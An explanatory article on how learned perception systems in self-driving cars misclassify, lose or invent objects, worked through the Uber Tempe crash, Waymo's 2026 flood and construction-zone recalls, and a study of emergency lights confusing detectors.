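# Perception errors in self-driving cars: misclassified objects, unstable tracks and phantom detections

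## What does a learned perception system report, and what counts as an error?

A perception system in an automated car turns raw data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar into an estimate of what is around the vehicle. In most such cars, the estimate is a list of objects, such as vans and cyclists, each with a position, a size and a speed. In a learned system, engineers train a neural network on a large collection of images and laser scans in which people have marked the cyclists, vans and pedestrians by hand, rather than writing rules for what a cyclist looks like. The rest of the car's software uses this list to decide how to drive, so a wrong list can make the car brake for nothing or fail to brake for a person.

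The harm from such an error depends partly on whether someone is there to catch it. The engineering body SAE International sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. Both levels are driver assistance, and a human driver must supervise the whole time, even when there seems to be little to do. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback inside its permitted area and conditions, and Level 5 would remove those limits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel.

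In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the car worked. Uber had designed the system to drive itself at up to 45 mph on routes it had mapped beforehand, but an operator sat inside to oversee it, and Uber relied mainly on that person to prevent a collision in an emergency. The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, but both were inactive at the time of the crash.

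### From one frame to a driving decision

The three main sensors fail in different ways, which is the reason for carrying all of them.

- Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they can read a traffic light or the lettering on a sign. They measure distance only indirectly, and darkness, glare and heavy rain degrade the picture.
- Lidar times the return of laser pulses and so measures distance and three-dimensional shape precisely, by day or night. Its points thin out with range, until a distant pedestrian may return only a handful, and fog or spray scatters the pulses.
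- Radar does the same with radio waves, works in fog and darkness, and reads an object's speed towards or away from the car directly from the shift in frequency. It resolves angles coarsely, so it gives little idea of shape and can confuse a stopped car with a sign gantry overhead.

Uber's car had ten cameras, one lidar on the roof with a range of over 100 metres, and eight radars that alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65 metres.

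A frame is one round of data from the car's sensors, often covering a tenth of a second. As the car comes up behind a cyclist who is about to pass a parked van, the cameras deliver images and the lidar delivers a cloud of points, each one a distance in a known direction. From this data the detector, a trained network, proposes a large number of candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for every class it knows. The class with the highest score, such as "cyclist", becomes the label, and its score becomes the confidence score. Software then discards every candidate whose confidence score is below a set threshold, say 0.5. The network learns to produce these scores, and a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right eight times out of ten, so engineers have to check separately how closely the scores match the detector's actual accuracy.

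Neighbouring candidates tend to cover the same cyclist, so several nearly identical boxes usually pass the threshold. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount. It repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains, and the boxes left at the end are the frame's detections.

Each detection describes a single frame, and the tracker links detections over time. It keeps a set of tracks from earlier frames, each with an estimated position, heading and velocity, and uses them to predict each object's current position. It then pairs these predictions with the new detections, usually by closeness or overlap. The tracker corrects each matched track, typically with a Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less noisy. An unmatched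 detection may start a new track. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a few frames using prediction alone, then deletes it if it still has no match.

The next step is to guess what each object will do. The Uber system, as the NTSB described it, sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It combined lidar, radar and camera data for this, with a ranking that favoured some tracking methods over others and took account of how recent each observation was. It then assigned the object a goal. A vehicle in a travel lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of following that lane. From the goal and the object's earlier positions the system generated several possible paths, and if one of them crossed the car's own path, the planning software changed the car's course or speed. The class is therefore much more than a caption on a screen, since it shapes where the car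 expects the object to go. (Some newer cars replace most of this chain with one network that outputs a driving path directly.)

### When a box counts as correct

Checking a detector requires a true answer to compare it with. Human annotators usually provide that by drawing a box around each real object in recorded data. A reported box will almost never coincide with theirs to the pixel, so testers need a rule for how close is close enough. The standard one is intersection over union, or IoU. For a reported box A and a true box B,

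IoU = area of (A ∩ B) ÷ area of (A ∪ B)

The numerator is the area the two boxes share, and the denominator is the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. For three-dimensional boxes, volume replaces area.

Suppose a cyclist's true box in the image is 60 pixels wide and 120 tall. If the detector reports a box of the right size but 15 pixels too far to one side, the shared area is 45 × 120 = 5,400 pixels and the combined area is 9,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A shift of 30 pixels, half the cyclist's width, lowers the IoU to 0.33. Under a common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct, but the second counts as two errors, a reported box that matches no real object and a real cyclist that no box matches. Most tests compare boxes class by class, so a cyclist detected as a pedestrian also counts as two errors.

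IoU measures displacement relative to the size of the object. Seen from above, a pedestrian takes up a square perhaps 60 centimetres wide. If the reported box is 30 centimetres too far forward, the IoU is 0.33, which counts as a failure. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car gives an IoU of 0.88. The formula does not account for where the object is relative to the self-driving car's path, which is one reason to be careful with accuracy scores based on it. Non-maximum suppression generally uses the same ratio to decide which boxes are duplicates.

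### Ten frames of a cyclist

Four kinds of error can occur within a single frame. The system can give a real object the wrong class (a misclassification), fail to report a real object (a missed object), or report something that does not exist or is not an obstacle, such as a shadow (a phantom detection). It can also detect and classify an object correctly but get the position or size of its box wrong.

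Other errors appear only when outputs are compared across frames. Flicker is a detection that appears and disappears, or a class label that switches back and forth, while the object does not change. Jitter is frame-to-frame noise in the estimated position, size, heading or velocity of a tracked object. In a fragmentation, the track of one real object breaks off and later resumes. In an identity switch, the system assigns a real object to a different track or swaps the tracks of two objects.

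Misclassifications, unstable tracks and phantom detections can all occur within one second. In this invented example, a car recording ten frames per second approaches a parked van. A cyclist starts about three metres behind the van, rides towards it at 4 metres per second and draws level with its rear door in the ninth frame. The door has a life-size picture of a runner on it. The detector's threshold is 0.5. The tracker labels the van track 1 and the cyclist track 2. It keeps a track in memory for up to three frames without detections, but does not report it during those frames.

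| Frame | Report for the cyclist | Other reports | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.81, track 2 | van, 0.94, track 1 | none |
| 2 | pedestrian, 0.56, track 2 | van as before | misclassification |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.63, track 2 | van as before | flicker (of the class) |
| 4 | none; best score 0.42 | van as before | missed object |
| 5 | none; best score 0.38 | van as before | missed object |
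| 6 | cyclist, 0.66, track 2 | van as before | flicker (of the detection), fragmentation |
| 7 | cyclist, 0.74, track 2 | picture of the runner: pedestrian, 0.58, track 3 | phantom detection |
| 8 | cyclist, 0.71, track 2, box half a width too far to the right | picture again, 0.55, track 3 | badly placed box, phantom detection |
| 9 | cyclist, 0.77, track 3 | van's box jumps 15 cm forward | identity switch, jitter |
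| 10 | cyclist, 0.83, track 3 | van's box jumps 15 cm back | jitter |

Someone checking these frames one at a time would pass frames 3, 6, 9 and 10, because in each the detector found the cyclist, with the right class and a good box. The van's box in frame 9 would pass too, since a 15-centimetre shift on a van five metres long still gives an IoU of 0.94. But a shift of 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second implies that the parked van is moving at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. A filter will smooth out much of this false motion, but it will also react more slowly when a vehicle does pull out.

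One error can also cause another. The picture on the door is harmless in frame 7, when it only adds a pedestrian who stands still. Two frames later the cyclist passes in front of it, and the tracker finds one detection where it expects two and pairs it with the wrong track. The cyclist now has the history of a stationary runner, so the car's estimate of the cyclist's speed may drop towards zero just as the cyclist moves out around the van. A car at 45 mph covers four metres during the two missed frames.

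### Perception error or planning error?

A car can drive badly even with a correct list of detected objects. One way to locate a fault is to imagine replacing the list with what was actually there. If the car would still have done the wrong thing, the error is in planning.

A recall in the spring of 2026 shows how hard that test is to apply from outside. On 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water carried it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Waymo recalled the driving system on 3,791 vehicles, all it had that were capable of driverless operation. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall of this kind means that it formally reports a defect and makes the change itself. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration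 (NHTSA), wrote in its acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that on higher-speed roads the software could let the car slow down and then drive into standing water.

Detection alone therefore does not explain the failure. Waymo's own filing, which the regulator published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states more explicitly that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". This suggests that perception worked and planning did not, but Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, and the word "potentially" leaves room for doubt. Whether a car can cross depends on the depth of the water, which none of the three sensors can reliably measure through a muddy surface. If the perception system can report only that there is water ahead and that it may be deep,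 the planning software must either stop for puddles or risk driving into a creek.

Waymo's cars have since erred in both directions. In early May, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, one blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Later that month, another got stuck three times during one trip in Atlanta. Its passenger told her own newspaper, in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), that it had driven into one flooded road at normal speed. If her account is right, that car seems more likely to have missed the water than the San Antonio car, which at least slowed down.

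The fixes do not settle the question either. Waymo first responded, on the day of the San Antonio accident, by changing its maps and restricting when and where its cars could drive in bad weather, which left detection and planning unchanged. The Atlanta flooding exposed a weakness in that approach because it began before any official flash-flood advisory had gone out. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September, after updates that included the ability to detect floodwater, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). That update suggests Waymo did not think its cars already detected floods well enough. On 18 November Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in heavy rain, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get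 stuck* (2026) reports that the trouble this time was mostly cars that stopped and blocked intersections.

In another recall, Waymo named both kinds of error without saying which had occurred in every case. Its cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones, which the company attributed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the zone. Six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs without recognizing them, which is a perception error. For the seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, Waymo did not specify which of the two errors was responsible, or whether both were. A software update in June improved recognition of construction zones and gave higher priority to avoiding them. After the update, Waymo counted eight more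 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The company has recalled 4,488 vehicles over the problem and is keeping them off freeways until it has a better remedy.

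## Why do objects get the wrong class, and what happens when the class keeps changing?

A detector can only choose among the classes that its engineers listed before training. Uber's test car had only four, including "other" for an unknown object. For each candidate box a network computes one raw score per class, and many detectors convert these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With K classes and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

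p_i = exp(z_i) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The probabilities always add up to 1, so one class can gain only what the others lose. This causes trouble when an object resembles two classes. A person pushing a bicycle, for example, has the upright body of a pedestrian and the wheels and frame of a bicyclist. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the raw scores are 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.8 for bicyclist, 0.5 for vehicle and 0.2 for "other". Softmax then gives pedestrian 0.45 and bicyclist 0.37, and the last two classes share the remaining 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would discard this detection, although 82 per cent of the probability lies on two classes that both mean a person in the road. With a lower threshold, the label would narrowly be "pedestrian". If the person turns slightly in the next frame, so that the wheels show more clearly and the raw score for bicyclist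 rises to 2.1, the label changes to "bicyclist", with a probability of 0.44 against 0.40 for pedestrian.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores. An overturned trailer that scores −5 for vehicle and −8 for every other class is labeled "vehicle" with a probability of 0.87, the same as if the scores had been 5 and 2. A high probability therefore means that one class fits better than the others on the list, even if none fits well. Some detectors instead score each class separately between 0 and 1, so "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" can both score high. But the downstream software usually keeps only the class with the highest score, so the label flips just as easily when two scores are close.

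A car being towed fits poorly into a single class for a different reason: it looks like an ordinary car but moves with the tow truck, sometimes backwards. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions that Waymo once recalled its software because it might wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. This description concerns prediction, so the label may well have been right, but "vehicle" normally implies something that steers itself.

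### Rare objects, distant objects and familiar places

Some objects are on the network's list of classes but hardly appear in the training data. A network that learns from labelled examples also learns how common each class is among them, and this matters most when the sensors provide little other information. Suppose a wheelchair user is four times as likely as someone on foot to appear as a certain blurred shape, but the training data contain 200 people on foot for every wheelchair user. The odds are then 50 to 1 that the shape is someone on foot. That is the best guess across the whole training set, so more training on the same data will not remove the error when the shape is a wheelchair user.

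Unusual versions of common things can cause similar trouble. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into its lane. The NTSB mentions the incident but doesn't say whether the system misclassified the bollard, missed it or got its position wrong.

Distance makes all of this worse. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring points at 25 metres are about 9 centimetres apart horizontally and 17 centimetres apart vertically, and a pedestrian returns nearly 70 of them. At 100 metres both gaps are four times as wide, which leaves about four points, too few to tell a person from a signpost by shape. An object's image in a camera shrinks in the same proportion, but it starts with far more detail.

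When the sensors capture little data on an object, a network gets much of its evidence from the surroundings. It learns to do this from its training data, where people mostly walk on pavements and crosswalks and most objects in the middle of a travel lane are vehicles, so using location as a clue can lower its training error. Location helps the network identify a pedestrian on a crosswalk from a few sensor points, but misleads it when someone crosses a dark road between junctions.

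### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, just before 10 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe at a place with no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. From the car's own records the NTSB reconstructed what the system had taken her for, and where it had expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
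| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | static, partly in the car's lane |
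| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her early, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still roughly 110 metres away and she was in the middle of the two left-turn lanes. But under a rule in the software, the system stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. A single position doesn't show movement, so the system mostly predicted that the newly labelled object would stay where it was. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 1.4 metres in a second. If the system had kept the positions together, the first few seconds of them would have clearly shown someone crossing towards the car's lane.

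Flicker explains only part of the failure. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed on "bicycle", and the system predicted that she would ride along the neighbouring lane because it assigned vehicles and bicycles in a travel lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", and ignored them as obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, but the system could extend their path from their measured velocity if the label held steady. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, the label most likely to produce a predicted path across the road.

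The NTSB attributes the system's failure to label her a pedestrian to where she crossed, since Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But the system did have a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so this explains the missing path prediction better than the missing label. The NTSB does not describe Uber's training data, so it is unknown how much the bicycle, the distance or the setting each contributed to the wrong labels. A tracker that combined class evidence over several frames would have switched labels less often, but it could have settled on "bicycle" and kept predicting the wrong path.

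### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds the system noticed an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. Only then did the system register an emergency. (The car had already begun to slow slightly, but for a right turn at the next junction.)

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car first held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because its unfinished system raised false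 alarms, and reacting to each one with an extreme manoeuvre would be dangerous.

If the hazard was still there when the second was up, and the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked, up to those limits. If it could no longer avoid the collision that way, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, but it did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The car did the latter in Tempe, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, at 40 mph. The NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun to slow down before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

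At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. By rough calculation, it would have needed 26 metres to stop, even with full braking of 7 metres per second squared from the first instant. With Uber's limit on jerk, immediate braking would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 34 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, it would have lowered the speed to about 23 mph. Suppression therefore removed a chance to make the crash less severe, but the chance to avoid it by braking had already been lost during the preceding four seconds of changing labels.

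### What Uber changed, and what the NTSB blamed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its system now kept an object's earlier positions after a class change and predicted paths from both the class and the whole history. Uber also dropped action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking now stayed active during automated driving. The two companies had previously considered this impossible because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out such a rule with Volvo.

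Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. By Uber's account, the new version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that moment. Stopping from 45 mph within 88 metres requires little more than a third of the braking limit, so the result is plausible. But Uber ran the test itself, on a single crash whose outcome it knew, and the new software included changes not listed here. We cannot tell from the simulation how much of the improvement came from keeping the object's tracking history and how much from a better classifier.

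There is even less evidence on false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for hazards that were not there. But Uber had resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, and a slow car on a familiar route rarely has reason to make an emergency stop.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* attributes the crash mainly to the operator rather than the software. The probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB also lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop watching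 a system that usually works, as contributing factors. It traces all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

That list does not include the changing labels, although a proper risk assessment might have caught a design that did not account for people crossing between junctions. The operator and the software also failed at the same point. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the second when the car delayed braking, but the only alert in the NTSB's timeline sounded when that second was over, and the tablet on the console had shown nothing that required her input.

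### When the car misreads a whole scene

A car can also misread a scene in which it has labelled every object correctly. A construction zone consists of cones, signs, trucks and workers, and the car has to infer from their arrangement which lanes are closed. The car may detect every cone and still drive between two of them if its software doesn't interpret a row of cones as a lane closure.

Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles concerns at least partly this kind of failure, since "failing to recognize the construction zone" was one of the two causes the company gave NHTSA. The filing does not specify which cause applied in California, and news outlets gave different explanations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* blamed a failure to recognize closures and construction zones in both Arizona and California. Transport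 Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* attributed the California entries to the other cause, wrong priorities.

Waymo's amended filing with NHTSA, dated 2 July, lists a third change besides the better recognition and changed priorities of the June update. The car now slows when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, so it can respond before the system has settled on a label. Uber's 2018 software, by contrast, tied its predictions closely to the object's current label. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to make more remote help available if one entered. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless-capable cars had the new software by 29 June.

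The closed-lane incidents of October and early November happened anyway, and on 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls. It is unclear whether Waymo blames perception for the first, which concerns closed freeway lanes. In its public statement, in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo says that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving "in unusual circumstances", but gives no cause.

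A more specific account comes from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, which draws on the car site Carscoops. According to the article, eight of the cars did not correctly identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. That would be a perception error, but the wording is second-hand and translated, so it is weak evidence of what Waymo concluded. Waymo had tightened its operating limits on 6 November, three days before the last three closed-lane incidents.

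Rivers reports that on 10 November a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing all the traffic behind them in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The car may have detected each police vehicle correctly but failed to recognize the roadblock, or it may have recognized the roadblock and planned badly. It is unclear from Rivers' account which happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing their repeated entries into active construction zones.

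The second November recall has a clearer cause and more closely resembles the Tempe failure. In May a Waymo car reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong, the system correctly recognized the officer's signal to stop, and the car stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the traffic. Waymo found that the system had not kept the stop instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had similarly set aside correct information, in its case an object's earlier positions, when the label changed. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause, and The Straits Times reports that it finished updating the software on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

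## Why do detections flicker, and why do real objects disappear?

A detector gives an object a new confidence score in every frame and reports the object only if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The score varies slightly between frames even when the object is still. If the threshold is 0.5, this variation doesn't affect the detection of an object whose score averages 0.9. But if the score averages 0.58, it falls below the threshold in some frames and the detection disappears, although the network's output has hardly changed.

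An object's confidence score can change between frames for several reasons. Camera sensors add random noise to every pixel, and the exposure changes when the car drives under a bridge. Most image networks shrink the picture in stages, so an edge that shifts by one pixel can fall into a different block of pixels and change the input to later stages. Lidar pulses hit slightly different parts of the object in each sweep. A distant pedestrian who returns four points in one frame may return three in the next, which removes a quarter of the lidar evidence.

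Suppose the scores scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. An object that averages 0.58 then falls below 0.5 in about 5 per cent of frames, and one that averages 0.70 does so in about one frame in 30,000. Flicker therefore mostly affects objects that are small, distant, partly hidden or unusual. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would cut the first object's misses to about one frame in 6,000, but it would also let through every phantom detection that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. (Some trackers apply a lower threshold only to objects they are already following.)

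Non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes, also uses a fixed limit on how much two boxes can overlap. Two cyclists riding side by side may have boxes with an overlap (IoU) of 0.48 in one frame and 0.52 in the next. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box in the second frame as a duplicate, and one cyclist disappears even though both scored well.

### How often gaps occur

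Take a detector that finds a certain object in 95 per cent of frames, at 10 frames per second. Five seconds contain 50 frames. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of five seconds without a gap is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of no gap, the detector would have to find the object in 99.9 per cent of frames.

If misses were independent from one frame to the next, they would be easy to repair, because nearly all the gaps would last a single frame. The tracker in the earlier cyclist example could bridge them, since it keeps a track in memory for up to three frames.

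Real misses cluster because whatever lowered an object's score in one frame is probably still there in the next. A tenth of a second later, the object is at almost the same distance and angle, in the same light and behind the same lamp post. In a simple model where the overall miss rate is still 5 per cent but each miss has an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being followed by another, the average gap lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 frames. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent, gaps must start as often as they end, so only 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 1 per cent, of detections can be followed by a miss.

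| Over five seconds, with 95% of frames detected | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of no gap | 8% | 57% |
| Average number of gaps | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Average length of a gap | 1.05 frames | 5 frames |
| Chance of a gap of four frames or more | about 1 in 3,600 | nearly 1 in 4 |

The second detector's gaps are much more dangerous, even though it looks steadier on a screen. About half of them last longer than a three-frame memory, and a car at 45 mph travels ten metres during an average gap.

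### What hides an object for longer

The simplest cause of a long gap is another object in the way. If the car is standing still and a pedestrian walks along the far side of a five-metre van at 1.4 metres per second, the van hides them for about 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames at 10 frames per second. The detector has no sensor data on the pedestrian during that time, so the software has to maintain the track from earlier frames. When a pedestrian is only partly hidden, the detector may still miss them, because a head and shoulders above a parked car's bonnet look different from the whole figures that make up most of the training data.

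Dark surfaces shorten a lidar's range. For an object that fills the laser beam, the echo's strength is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range is proportional to the square root of reflectivity. If a lidar can detect a van that reflects 80 per cent of the light from up to 200 metres away, it can detect a van that reflects 10 per cent from only about 70 metres away. Cameras have a similar problem with dark clothing at night.

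Lidar can miss thin objects that lie between its beams. In the earlier example, the rows of lidar points were 17 centimetres apart vertically at 25 metres. A taut, level chain three centimetres thick at that distance has roughly a one in six chance of being hit by at least one row, if we ignore the width of the beam. A signpost of the same thickness is easier to detect because it crosses many rows. In a camera image, the chain may be only a pixel or two thick, and a box drawn around it is almost entirely background.

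In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 robotaxis because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It reported 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none with injuries, and had already changed the software by the time of the recall. NHTSA had opened an investigation the year before, partly because Waymo's cars had hit some objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. The cars may have missed the chains because they are thin, but that explanation is less plausible for a solid gate, which a car may have detected without treating it as a barrier. Tesla claims better detection of "small animals, road debris, and chains" in its November 2026 release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), but gives no figure for any of them.

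Fog, smoke and dust weaken everything behind them. In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, then the share left at distance d is about

exp(−3d ÷ V)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22 per cent of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so only about 5 per cent of its usual echo returns from the same car. Radar loses very little. Inside the camera, glare drives some pixels to their maximum value, which erases the detail there, and scatters light over the rest of the image.

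A network can also miss an object that the sensors recorded clearly, if nothing like it appeared in the training data. Physical causes and gaps in the training data often coincide, because fog, low sun and flashing lights at night are rare in ordinary driving and so in the data.

### Flashing lights on emergency vehicles

Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit about 16 stationary emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) tested whether flashing lights could have contributed. The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with blue and red emergency lights, which were off for 15 seconds and on for 15. The researchers then ran four publicly available detectors on every frame.

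With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they dipped below 0.4. One detector gave the Civic 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The researchers attribute this to lens flare, which changed the colours of the car in the image. In a test with blue lights, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded the same rhythm, which is good evidence that the lamps caused the dips.

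A score that rises and falls 1.3 times per second can also leave gaps too long for a tracker to bridge. At 10 frames per second, one cycle lasts about eight frames. If the score is too low for half of each cycle, the gap is about four frames long, and the tracker in the cyclist example could bridge only three. Feldman and colleagues ran three common trackers on one detector's output, and none made up for the lost detections. Such trackers normally report an object only when it matches a current detection, even if they keep its track in memory.

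The effect varied with the colour of the lamps. One detector, Faster R-CNN, scored the car above 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames with blue lamps, but below 0.4 in a fifth of frames with red and blue lamps. Darkness also made the scores less stable. In a separate test with a phone camera five metres from a car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. Both scores are above a detection threshold of 0.5, so flashing lights do not always make a car disappear.

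Missing training data may be part of the explanation. The researchers found that BDD100K, a public set of 100,000 driving images, lacked pictures of emergency lights at night. They added artificial lights to about 27,500 of its night images, retrained copies of the detectors on them, and combined these copies with the original detectors and a network that removes flare. For two detectors, this raised the average score for cars by 0.20 and the lowest score by 0.33. Because the fix also included flare removal, the improvement does not prove that the missing data caused the problem.

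The study also does not establish what happened in the 16 crashes. The footage came from a Tesla camera, but the detectors were not Tesla's, and Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System* allows that most carmakers may already have hardened their systems against flashing lights. The researchers themselves cite driver distraction as the primary cause identified so far. NHTSA did tell them that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights. (The researchers also point out that someone could use such lights deliberately to hide a vehicle.)

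Crashes of this kind have continued. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the car's driver-assistance system on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that the lights had affected it. In December 2023, after NHTSA investigated the earlier crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars, mainly to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers attentive. The recall therefore did not test whether better detection would prevent such crashes.

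### Tesla's cameras in fog, glare and dust

Flashing lights make confidence scores rise and fall, but fog or low sun can keep the scores low for as long as the conditions last. The output then looks the same as on an empty road, because a list of detections has no entry for "could not tell". A car therefore needs a separate check that its sensors are working well enough.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The warning matters most with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and follows a route but is still a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to take over when it fails.

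NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in poor visibility, PE24031, in October 2024, after four crashes. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, as CarComplaints.com reports in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. When the agency closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one and another with an injury.

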